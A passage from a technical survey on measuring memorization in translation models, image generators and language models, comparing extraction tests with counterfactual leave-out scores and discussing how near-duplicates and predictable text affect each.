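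The extractive test can also miss memorized pairs. The Dutch reference that omits the "little adventure" has a high counterfactual score, but it translates the last words of the source, "started to change". A system that had memorized the pair might still need those words to produce the reference exactly.

Another control that takes little compute is a second model that was not trained on the data. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Bloomz, a multilingual language model trained on the FLORES translation test set, with a version of Llama that reportedly was not. Bloomz got BLEU scores of 40 to 90 on FLORES when translating into eight of the 15 languages tested. For three of those eight, it scored near zero on other test sets when translating from English, so it had memorized the FLORES references rather than learned to translate.

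Bloomz didn't need the original source sentences to produce high-scoring translations. Tan and colleagues replaced the Vietnamese sources with new Vietnamese versions translated from Portuguese, which scored only 31 BLEU against the originals, and Bloomz's Tamil output still scored 79. They also propose replacing all the names in the sources as a way to detect memorization. This lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered Llama's by about 10, probably because the references still contained the old names. The drop therefore means little without a control model.

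### Both tests on the same training data

Dankers and Raunak studied extractive memorization in distillation, where a smaller student model trains on a teacher's translations of the training sources. For five translation directions, they compared each student with a baseline of the same size trained on the original references. They also made the extraction test stricter by excluding pairs for which an early match could occur without memorization, such as those with very short sources or large differences in length.

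The student saw only the original references that the teacher had reproduced, 18.4% of them on average. Even so, its rate of extractive memorization, measured as a share of the references it reproduced, was on average 57% higher than the baseline's. For English–German, the rates were 0.875% for the teacher, 0.627% for the student and 0.356% for the baseline.

Students also memorized text from the teacher's translations. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", completed the country's name in German and added "AmarillasLatinas.net", which was in the missing part of the source. This is stronger evidence than the Peru example, because nothing in the prefix suggests a website's name. The teacher didn't add it when given the same four words.

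Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation reduced memorization in image models compared with ordinary training. In translation, distillation appears to increase memorization, but the image study used counterfactual scores and the translation study used an extraction test, so the difference may come from the tests rather than the task.

Dankers and Raunak also estimated counterfactual scores, so they could have checked this, but they did not report how many pairs in each score group were extractively memorized. For English–German, they trained ten more teacher models on random halves of the data, which gave about five IN and five OUT models per pair. For the other directions, they used one of each. In their experiments, students and baselines reproduced fewer of the references with high scores, probably because the smaller systems lack the capacity to learn them.

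So none of these studies compares the two tests pair by pair, although Raunak and Menezes called for this in 2022. The comparison would require no further training for English–German, because Dankers and Raunak have already computed both results. The tests would probably disagree about repeated text. Dankers and colleagues found slightly lower counterfactual scores for references that occurred more often (a correlation of −0.15), whereas in the 2022 study the extraction rate was higher for pairs that occurred twice than for pairs that occurred once.

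## Image generators: near-copies and leave-out likelihood

An image generator almost never reproduces a training image pixel for pixel. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and a copy that looks perfect can differ slightly in most of them. An extraction test for images therefore needs a rule for how close a copy has to be. The counterfactual test doesn't require matching outputs to training images, but it does need a measure of the model's performance on a single image. Image generation has no correct answer to score against, so one option is to use likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the image.

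### Likelihood with and without an image

Extending Feldman's definition to image generators, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, scored each training image xᵢ as

M(i) = log P(xᵢ | S) − log P(xᵢ | S without xᵢ).

Here S is the training set, and P(xᵢ | S) is the probability of the image, averaged over training runs on S. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 10 means that training on the image makes it about 22,000 times as probable (e¹⁰). Removing an image changes its likelihood little if the training set contains many similar images, because they also raise that likelihood. If there are few similar images, nearly all of the likelihood may come from training on the image itself, so it falls sharply when the image is removed.

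Retraining without each image in turn would take too long, so van den Burg and Williams borrowed a procedure from cross-validation:

1. Split the dataset at random into ten equal parts.
2. Train ten models, each on all the parts except one.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of every image under every model.
4. Repeat the first three steps ten times with new splits.
5. For each image, take the log of its average probability under the IN models and subtract the log of its average probability under the OUT models.

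This requires 100 models at an inclusion rate of 90%, and gives each image 90 IN models and 10 OUT models. The last step averages probabilities, not their logarithms, so a single model can dominate the result. If one OUT model's log-likelihood for an image is 20 higher than the others', it almost entirely determines the OUT average. Such a model is more likely to be among the 90 IN models than the 10 OUT models, which may raise the scores even of images that the models have not memorized.

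Van den Burg and Williams trained variational autoencoders on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), with all images at 32 by 32 pixels. These models learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. They generate new images by decoding random lists.

| Dataset | Training images | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
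| MNIST | 60,000 | −18 | 4.4 | 210 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | −180 | 97 | 900 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | −450 | 60 | 6,500 |

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, because the scale of the likelihood depends on the kind of image. Even within a dataset, typical scores can differ between classes. Van den Burg and Williams therefore used a relative cut-off and called the top 5% of images in each dataset highly memorized.

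Some of the highly memorized images looked odd, but others looked much like images with low memorization scores. Among the handwritten digits, stray marks appeared in both groups. Not all highly memorized images were outliers in likelihood, either. In CelebA, more than half of them had likelihoods within the central 90% of the whole dataset when the model had trained on them.

Training on an image can greatly increase its likelihood. One MNIST image was an extreme outlier under models trained without it, with a log-likelihood of about −178. Under models trained with it, its log-likelihood was about −97, which is about average for images of the same digit.

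That digit comes from an experiment with a low learning rate, in which the loss was about the same on training and test images. The gap between training and test loss is an average over all images, so a few large memorization scores hardly affect it. Researchers sometimes take the absence of a gap as evidence that a model has not memorized anything, but a model can memorize a few images without producing one. With a higher learning rate, the top scores were already large before a gap appeared, so stopping training early would not have prevented the memorization.

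### Why nearest-neighbour checks miss it

The common way to look for memorization in an image generator is to generate some images and find the closest training image to each. Van den Burg and Williams give several reasons why this can fail. Shifting an image by a few pixels makes it distant from the original in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Finding no copies in a small sample of outputs also doesn't show that the model has memorized no images.

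They also compared their score with a nearest-neighbour measure. For each training image, they divided the distance to the closest validation image by the distance to the closest generated image. A ratio above 1 suggests copying, because the model's outputs come closer to the training image than real unseen images do. On CelebA and MNIST, the ratio was not strongly related to the memorization score.

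Van den Burg and Williams point out that the two measures describe different things. The score measures how much an image's likelihood depends on training on that image, while the ratio depends on which images the model happened to generate and on whether pixel distance is a sensible measure of similarity. A model can assign an image far more likelihood because it was trained on it and still almost never generate anything close to it, so the weak relationship between the measures doesn't show that the score is the better guide to copying.

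### Searching Stable Diffusion for near-copies

Most of the extraction research concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, count a training image x as extractable if an efficient method that does not receive x can get the model to produce an image x̂ with

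√( Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / d ) ≤ δ,

where d is the number of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set δ to 0.15 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model with 890 million parameters. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. The rule is deliberately strict. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognizable portrait, but it was more than 0.3 away from every training image and didn't count.

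The search had four steps:

1. Find the 350,000 most duplicated images among the 160 million in the training set, including near-duplicates.
2. Use each one's caption as a prompt and generate 500 images, or 175 million in total.
3. Flag a caption if at least ten of its 500 images are nearly identical to one another. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so agreement suggests a memorized image.
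4. Compare the flagged outputs with the training images.

Plain pixel distance produced false matches in the third step because many unrelated images shared a grey background. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

The search found 94 images that met the criterion, and manual inspection raised the total to 109. Most had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. Of the images found, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the others were products, logos or posters.

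Because the search started from duplicated images, it couldn't measure how often the model copies images that occur only once. Nasr and colleagues looked for these separately. They wanted to find candidates with a counterfactual test, but training a single large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so they picked images that were far from their neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual images. Imagen, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, reproduced 3 of the 500 they tried, and all 3 occurred only once in its training data.

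Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set. Nasr and colleagues describe this rate as much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but part of the difference may come from comparing the 1,000 most duplicated images in one dataset with the 350,000 most duplicated in the other.

### Diffusion models trained on halves of CIFAR-10

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to study copying under controlled conditions. These models took no prompts, so the researchers generated about 65,000 images from each, roughly a million in total, and compared them all with the training set.

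A fixed distance threshold failed here because, even at 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many photographs. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided the distance to the closest training image by half the average distance to the 50 closest. A generated sky at 0.06 from its nearest neighbour no longer counted as a match, because many other skies were about as close. Another output did count at 0.07, because almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away.

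By this measure, the outputs included copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. A StyleGAN, an older type of image generator, copied 361 images after training on half of the data. The two sets had 244 images in common, while only about ten would be expected by chance. Some images therefore seem easier to memorize regardless of the type of model.

Nasr and colleagues also combined the two kinds of test in one experiment. They hid the left half of 100 images and had models fill it in 5,000 times, much as a language model completes a suffix from a prefix. They then kept the ten attempts that looked most like memorized content. These were clearly closer to the original when the model had trained on the image than when it had not. The comparison is needed because a model can often guess half of a symmetrical object from the other half.

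### Copied images and images with raised likelihood

The leave-out score and the search for near-copies would pick out largely different images. An image with 100 near-copies should have a leave-out score close to zero, because models trained without that image still train on the other copies. A leave-out test would therefore probably have missed most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. Van den Burg and Williams knew this and excluded memorization due to duplicates from the scope of their work.

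An extraction test would miss much of the memorization that leave-out likelihood detects. The MNIST experiments reduced each pixel to black or white, so the likelihood is the probability of one exact pattern. Training on the digit described above raised that probability from about 10⁻⁷⁷ to 10⁻⁴², which is still too low for anyone to generate enough samples to see the exact pattern. Near-copies are more probable than exact ones, but the leave-out score doesn't measure how much more.

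Nasr and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10 allows a more direct comparison because it also tested whether an image's loss differed between IN and OUT models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this membership test identified 71% of training images, while the models generated copies of only 2.5%. The easiest images to identify were visually very unusual, and the hardest were all duplicates. The models in the membership test received class labels and those in the copying experiment did not, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

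Image generators can copy training images that have no duplicates, as Imagen did with three images that occur only once. After Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, 986 training images still appeared among the outputs.

### How common near-copies are in newer models

Later studies mostly measure similarity with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. It converts each image to a list of numbers and compares the lists; identical images score 1. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the usual cut-offs are 0.7 for a full copy and 0.5 for a "template" copy. Webster (2023) introduced the template category in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* for outputs that keep most of a training image but vary certain parts. One example is an output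 that reproduces a shop's picture of a furnished room with different art on the wall.

Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated images by hand to check these cut-offs. SSCD distinguished full copies from unrelated images with 99.5% accuracy, but template copies from unrelated images with only 66%. Yet a random template copy scored higher than a random unrelated image 99% of the time, so the low accuracy probably comes from the cut-off, not the measure. SSCD can also miss a nearly perfect copy in which one small region differs.

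The result also depends on which training images the outputs are compared with. Di and colleagues found that 20 outputs from one prompt could match up to 17 different training images. A test that compares outputs only with the image originally paired with the prompt would miss most of these matches.

Rates for newer models come from very different tests. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) reports results for captions from Webster's list of memorized images, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) applies a similar list to Stable Diffusion 3. *Safer Prompts* (2025) instead uses captions drawn at random from a filtered part of the training data.

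| Source | Model | Captions tested | Criterion | Captions that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Diffusion Models Memorize* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 446 known, 20 images each | SSCD above 0.7 | 135 |
| *Safer Prompts* | Stable Diffusion 2 | 5,000 random, one image each | Similarity above 0.85 | 67 |
| *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* | Stable Diffusion 3 | 500 known | SSCD above 0.30 | 32 |

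Few captions passed even a very loose threshold on Stable Diffusion 3, a much better result than its predecessor's. But the captions came from images that earlier models had memorized, so they are a poor test of what Stable Diffusion 3 memorized from its own training data. Di and colleagues noted in 2025 that no collection of known memorized images existed for newer models.

Other evidence is mixed on whether newer models memorize less. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-duplicates as hard to elicit from modern models, and its test set contains only about 25 clear cases. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a known template in full but still reproduced recognizable parts, such as a person in a particular pose. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety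 benchmark, reports more memorization in later Stable Diffusion models than in earlier ones, and version 2 memorized the most of any model tested. But its results mostly concern recognizable concepts rather than pixel-level copies.

A low rate of copying in ordinary use also doesn't show how much a model has retained. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that standard sampling rarely produces.

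The highest recent count comes from a different type of generator, the autoregressive image model, which converts a picture to tokens and predicts them in sequence. An experimenter can therefore prompt it with the beginning of a training image, as in discoverable extraction. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, first ran every ImageNet training image through each model once and kept the five best-predicted images per class. They then gave the model the first tokens of these 5,000 images and let it complete the rest.

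VAR-d30, a model with 2.1 billion parameters, reproduced 698 training images with an SSCD of at least 0.75. RAR-XXL reproduced 36, and MAR-H, which generates its tokens by diffusion, reproduced only 5. None of the copies matched the original token for token, so the exact-match test used for text would have missed them all. The method reproduced no validation images, which makes it unlikely that good prediction alone explains the copies. Many of the copied images had a background that was unusual for their class, and Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that including part of it in the prompt was enough to trigger the copy.

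### Leave-out tests for diffusion models

Leave-out tests for diffusion models remain small. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines counterfactual memorization as the change in an image's log-likelihood when the image is added to the training set. This is almost the same as van den Burg and Williams's definition, but it averages the logarithms over training runs, so one unusual model has less effect.

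Calculating the likelihood of an image under a diffusion model takes a lot of compute, so Sule and colleagues measured the model's error in removing noise from the image instead. They trained models on 128 and on 1,024 ImageNet images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken too much compute, so they removed the ten most memorized images together and retrained. The gap in error between the two models opened early in training, levelled off, and widened again as nearly all the full model's outputs became copies. But they chose the ten images because the model had memorized them, so the experiment couldn't reveal images with a high counterfactual score that the model never copies.

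Research on attribution uses the same comparison to trace a generated picture to its sources. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the effect of a training image as the change in some measure of the generated picture after retraining without that image. *GUDA* (2026) defines the effect of a whole group of images, such as a CIFAR-10 class or an artistic style, by comparison with a model retrained without the group. It approximates that model through unlearning, which alters the existing model to behave as if it had never trained on the group. A group can have a large effect even when no single image in it does, because the remaining images make up for the loss of any one.

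## Near-duplicates: low counterfactual scores for text that is easy to reproduce

News articles with more near-duplicates had lower counterfactual scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues (a correlation of −0.39), while extraction rates rose with repetition in the GPT-Neo study. The two studies used different models and data, but *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on the same records.

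### Both tests on 1,500 questions and answers

Meeus and colleagues further trained GPT-Neo 1.3B, a pretrained language model, on records from Natural Questions, a collection of questions with reference answers. They used 1,000 unique records and 100 families of five, each containing one real record and four near-duplicates. They made each near-duplicate by replacing one random token of the real record's answer with another.

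They repeated the training 1,000 times, giving each record an independent 50% chance of entering each training set. A record's self-influence is the average loss of its OUT models minus the average loss of its IN models, so a higher score again means more memorization. If the loss is averaged per token and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 1.41 means that training on the record typically makes a correct token about four times as probable.

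For the extraction test, they gave each question to a model trained on all the records and compared its answer under greedy decoding with the reference answer. They measured similarity with BLEU, which combines the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match.

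| Mean ± standard deviation | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 ± 0.286 | 0.495 ± 0.133 |
| BLEU | 0.070 ± 0.114 | 0.363 ± 0.313 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records but five times the BLEU score. The exact factors depend on the design, in which near-duplicates come in families of five that differ by a token or two. The BLEU gap is probably due to repetition, since over three epochs a model trained on all the records is trained on each unique record three times and on members of each family fifteen times.

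A BLEU score of 0.363 is still far from word-for-word extraction. One record with near-duplicates is about a fish wholesaler, Lee Lantz, who invented the name "Chilean sea bass" in 1977. The model reproduced most of the answer, including a whole sentence about the American market, but credited the name to "John L. L. Smith in the 1960s". This output scored 0.499, but an exact-match test would count it as a failure.

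The unique records showed the opposite pattern, with high self-influence but an average BLEU score close to the 0.062 that the model got on one question it had never trained on.

### How copies lower the score

Suppose a text has c copies and each enters a training set independently at inclusion rate r. An OUT model for one copy has then seen none of the others with probability

(1 − r)^(c−1).

| Copies | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
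|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

If a model predicts 90% of the tokens after seeing at least one copy and 10% otherwise, the score of each copy is 0.8 times the probability that an OUT model, which is trained without that copy, saw none of the others either. With five copies, the score is 0.25 at an inclusion rate of 25%, 0.05 at 50% and 0.006 at 70%. Zhang and colleagues used 25% for text, and Feldman and Zhang used 70% for images, so the same five copies could get a noticeable score in one design and almost none in the other. A low inclusion rate helps only when there are few copies. With 100 copies, fewer than one OUT model in a trillion would be trained on none of them, even at 25%.

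In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, records with near-duplicates had 35% of the self-influence of unique records, much more than the 6% in the table. The model evidently did not learn everything from one copy, and more copies lowered the loss further. In that case, the score is the average gain from adding one more copy to however many the training set already contains.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives a formula for this gain in kernel ridge regression, a much simpler kind of model. After n identical copies, the model has made n/(n + λ) of its possible improvement, where a smaller λ means copies become redundant sooner. With λ = 2, the first copy contributes 1/3 of the possible improvement, and the next four contribute 1/6, 1/10, 1/15 and 1/21. Averaged over the number of other copies in a random half of the data, the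 gain from one more copy is 36% of the gain from the first. This is close to the observed 35%, but only because λ = 2 was picked to fit, so the formula illustrates the explanation but does not test it.

### Detecting near-duplicates from influence scores

Meeus and colleagues also computed the influence of every record on every other, which required no further training. They defined a record's influence margin as the largest influence on it divided by the second largest. The margin averaged 9.1 for unique records, whose predictions depend mainly on the record itself, and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates. It separated the two groups better than self-influence did. For one record they examined closely, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates.

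Low margins also revealed near-duplicates that nobody had planted. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and looked for the lowest margins among images with above-median self-influence. The image with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs in the next five cases.

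Six cases show that a low margin can reveal copies, but not how many copies it misses. Restricting the search to images with above-median self-influence probably excludes large groups of copies, because each copy's self-influence moves towards zero as the number of copies grows. The influence of every other copy also shrinks, until it is too small to distinguish from noise.

### Whether the low score is a mistake

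Zhang and colleagues designed the score to filter out common text, so by their standard a low score for one of five copies is correct. It means that removing that copy would hardly change the model's predictions, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to have a single web page removed from a training set.

Meeus and colleagues object that self-influence can severely underestimate the risk, because their model came closest to reproducing the records with the lower scores. Suppose five websites list the same private phone number. Each page may score close to zero, so an audit ranking pages by score would put all five near the bottom, even if a user can extract the number from the model.

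This is a strong objection to using the score to measure privacy risk, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. The definition concerns the effect of one document, while the risk usually comes from a piece of information, wherever it occurs. Adding up the copies' scores doesn't solve the problem. In the example with 90% and 10% accuracy, the scores of five copies at a 70% inclusion rate add up to about 0.03, but removing all five would lower accuracy by 0.8.

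### Leaving out all the copies together

The obvious repair is to treat the whole family as one unit. If G contains a text x and all its copies, the group score is

mem(G, x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains all of G] − E[M(A(S), x), where S contains none of G].

The experimenter makes one random draw per family instead of one per document, so every OUT model is trained without the text. In the example, the group score is 0.8 at any inclusion rate. The number of training runs stays the same, but the experimenter has to find the families before training starts.

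For small families, existing models may be enough. With five copies and a 25% inclusion rate, about 24% of models contain none of the copies, or roughly 95 of the 400 that Zhang and colleagues trained per collection. Comparing these with the models that contain x would give a similar score. At a 70% inclusion rate, only about 5 models in 2,000 would contain none of the five.

A group score does not isolate the effect of any one document, so Liu and colleagues varied the record and its family separately, training models on neither, one or both. They measured how well the model's score on the record distinguishes these conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

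| Data and task | Effect of the record, without its family | Effect of the family, without the record | Effect of the record, with its family |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AG-News, classification | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| AG-News, language modelling | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| CC-News, language modelling | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

In the classifiers, the record added almost nothing beyond its near-duplicates, but in the language models its exact wording still had a detectable effect, which agrees with the 35% that Meeus and colleagues found. Both AG-News rows use GPT-2 and the same news texts, so the difference between them is due to the training task.

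An auditor who doesn't know about a record's near-duplicates can easily mistake their effect for the record's own. On CC-News, Liu and colleagues set their test's threshold using models trained without an article's near-duplicates, aiming for a 1% error rate. When the near-duplicates were in the training data but the article was not, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7% of the time.

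Missing some members of a family also affects the results. In one text experiment with families of eight, Liu and colleagues tried to correct the test by adding known family members to the comparison models. The error rate was 70% when they added one member, 19% with two and 6% with four, close to the intended 5%. A leave-out test is probably more sensitive to missed members, because even if a search found four of the eight, OUT models could still learn the text from the other four.

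### Where to draw the line

A search for copies must define what counts as a copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a "fuzzy duplicate", or altered copy, contributes to memorization. They generated 100-token passages and tossed a coin for each one to decide whether to insert it and nine altered copies into a book or leave out all ten. They then trained GPT-Neo 1.3B on the books for one epoch and ran a membership test on the original passages.

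By repeating the experiment with exact copies, they found the number ν that gave the same test result as the original and its nine altered copies. The value of one altered copy, in exact copies, is then

ρ = (ν − 1)/9.

In one run with ten tokens changed, ν was 6.36, so ρ was about 0.60. The averages over five runs were:

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
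| Value in exact copies (ρ) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The decline is gradual, with no obvious point at which a text stops being a copy. Three models from other developers gave similar results. Altered copies also made extraction easier. After the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B had trained on one copy of a passage, Shilov and colleagues prompted it with the first half, and its continuations had an average BLEU score of 0.059. Adding nine copies with ten tokens changed raised the score to 0.170, and ten exact copies raised it to 0.308.

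Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Paraphrases by GPT-4o had a value of 0.34, while those by a smaller model, which kept less of the original wording, had a value of only 0.13. Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which garbles the meaning, still had a value of 0.43. A search based on edits should therefore find most of the copies that matter, at least after light training. Liu and colleagues found that after several epochs of training, paraphrases with almost no wording in common with the original (the AG-News families in the table above) also had a clear effect.

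Common similarity thresholds for near-duplicates look too strict for a leave-out test. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from CC-News using a standard threshold, a similarity of 0.8 in the five-token sequences that two texts share, and retrained. Groups of articles with similarities between 0.5 and 0.7 remained, and they still caused errors for 92% of absent articles, when the intended error rate was 5%. Zhang and colleagues' threshold, an edit similarity of 0.7, is looser in that it allows changes to up to 30% of the tokens. If the results for 100-token passages carry over to whole documents, a text just beyond that threshold still contributes about a third as much as an exact copy.

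Heavily altered copies can matter when there are enough of them. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection from which its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. For 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times, they estimated that each also has some 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. If each copy with 15 to 50 edits has at least 0.2 times the effect of an exact copy, together they would have the same effect as over 3,000 exact copies. This assumes that the effects add up, which can't be confirmed for thousands of copies from experiments with nine.

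Such searches take a lot of computation, and these estimates come from scanning only 5% of the collection. For an earlier study of the Pile, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), processing the data and finding exact repeats took about 96 hours on a 96-processor machine. Almost 30% of sequences with 32 to 1,024 exact copies also had at least one copy with at most four of 100 tokens changed. The GPT-Neo study counted only exact copies, so it may have attributed some of the effect of altered copies to exact repetition.

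Many of these copies are passages inside otherwise different documents. Leaving out the whole documents would remove their other text too, so the score would no longer measure the effect of the passage alone. A looser rule would also remove more text that is merely related. SlimPajama's Wikipedia articles on French communes follow nearly the same template, with only the name and a few facts changed. If a rule were loose enough to group them, the score would measure how well a model knows the template, even though the facts about any one commune may occur in only one article.

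## Predictable text: reproduction without memorization

A basic extraction test classifies predictable text, such as a counting sequence, as memorized even if the model never trained on a copy. To avoid this, the test needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model would have done without training on the text.

### The assumption behind extraction tests

Lesci and colleagues show that a basic extraction test silently sets this baseline to zero. For one particular model, they define the memorization of a text x as

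τ(x) = Y(x, trained on x) − Y(x, not trained on x),

where Y is the model's performance on the text. An experimenter can measure the first term directly, but the second describes a model that doesn't exist. Now let Y be 1 if greedy decoding produces the suffix from the prefix, and 0 if it doesn't. If a model that had not trained on x would never produce the suffix, the second term is 0 and

τ(x) = Y(x, trained on x).

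The right-hand side is the result of the extraction test, so under this assumption the test measures counterfactual memorization exactly. It does so for the finished model rather than for an average over training runs.

The assumption fails when the model would have produced the suffix without training on the text. Training on the text then had no effect, but the text still scores 1 on the test, which is the largest possible error. Over a sample of texts, the extraction rate exceeds the true average effect by the share of texts that the model would have completed without training on them.

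Lesci and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for long and complex strings, but not for short or simple ones. Rough arithmetic shows why both length and complexity matter. Suppose a model picks the right next token half the time in a text it has never seen, and its errors are independent. It completes a 10-token suffix about once in 1,000 texts and a 50-token suffix about once in 10¹⁵. If the text is formulaic and the model is right 99% of the time, it completes the 10-token suffix in 90% of texts and the 50-token suffix in 61%. A longer suffix therefore rules out lucky guesses in ordinary prose, but helps much less with boilerplate.

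### Texts that a retrained model still completes

Retraining can check the assumption. That is roughly what Liu and colleagues did in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. Prompt it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and keep the documents for which greedy decoding produces the next 25 tokens exactly.
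3. Remove these 50-token texts from the training data.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data and give it the same prompts.

The third step needs a rule for what to remove. The most lenient rule removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens, which made up 0.05% of the training data. The strictest removed any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the texts, which made up about 31%.

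After the lenient removal, the retrained models still completed about 40% of the texts. The share was similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After the strict removal, it fell to about 1%.

The texts still completed after the lenient removal included a plant description, a standard definition of dyslexia and a surname page from a genealogy site. After the strict removal, most were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues also picked a few of the completed texts at random, searched the original training data for passages within 20 edits of them, and found near-duplicates of every one.

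Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the lenient version with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed all exact copies of 1,000 memorized sequences, many from software licences and other boilerplate, and the new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences. The rate may be higher because the larger training set could contain more near-duplicates, or because of the choice of sequences.

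Both figures probably understate how many completions don't depend on the exact copies. The researchers chose texts that one particular model had completed, sometimes by chance. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, even the original model, which had trained on the sequences, completed fewer of them at other points in its training, so some of the missing 25.6% would have been missing anyway.

Cooper and colleagues reply that these experiments aren't evidence against extraction. A model that has trained on a near-duplicate has in effect seen the text, so a word-for-word completion still reflects memorization. This is a good answer to the 40% and 74.4% figures, and Liu and colleagues' own search supports it. But Cooper and colleagues also write that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates. That is unfair in the case of the strict removal, because a copy of a 50-token text would need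 changes in at least ten places to survive it.

But a model can also learn a text from heavily altered copies. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that were almost certainly not in their models' training data and generated up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one experiment they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on these versions, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. They had to construct this data themselves, though, and found nothing comparable among the natural completions.

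Zero is therefore nearly the right baseline for these web pages if "not trained on the text" means that the training data contain no close copy, since only about 1% of the completions remained. If it means only that the exact text is absent, zero is far too low.

### Matched text as a baseline

Retraining is out of the question for most large models, so Cooper and colleagues estimate predictability by testing the same model on new text. Their conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a case among comparable ones, works as follows:

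1. Choose the candidates, which are the training passages to test.
2. Draw N control passages in the same way and from the same kind of source, but from after the end of the model's training data.
3. Score every passage with the same model, prompting rule and decoding rule. The usual score is the generation probability of the suffix.
4. Choose a target false-positive rate α, and round α(N + 1) down to a whole number K.
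5. Sort the controls by score and use the K-th highest score as the threshold.
6. Count a candidate as memorized only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

This controls false positives because a candidate that is new text, drawn in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. It passes only if it lands in the top K, which happens with probability K/(N + 1), and ties can only lower that probability.

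With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, K is 5 and the certified rate is 5/5,001, just under 0.1%. The strictest setting is K = 1, which certifies a rate of 1/5,001. A target below that makes K zero, so no candidate can pass, and certifying a lower rate requires more controls.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. For K = 5, 95% of such sets give a threshold whose true false-positive rate is between 0.032% and 0.205%. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 passages of new text at this setting should expect about five to pass.

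The test also works when the prompt contains the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 new ones. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages correctly and 70.6% of the new ones. Because the controls score as high as the candidates, the threshold rises and the test yields no evidence of memorization.

### Why short suffixes mislead

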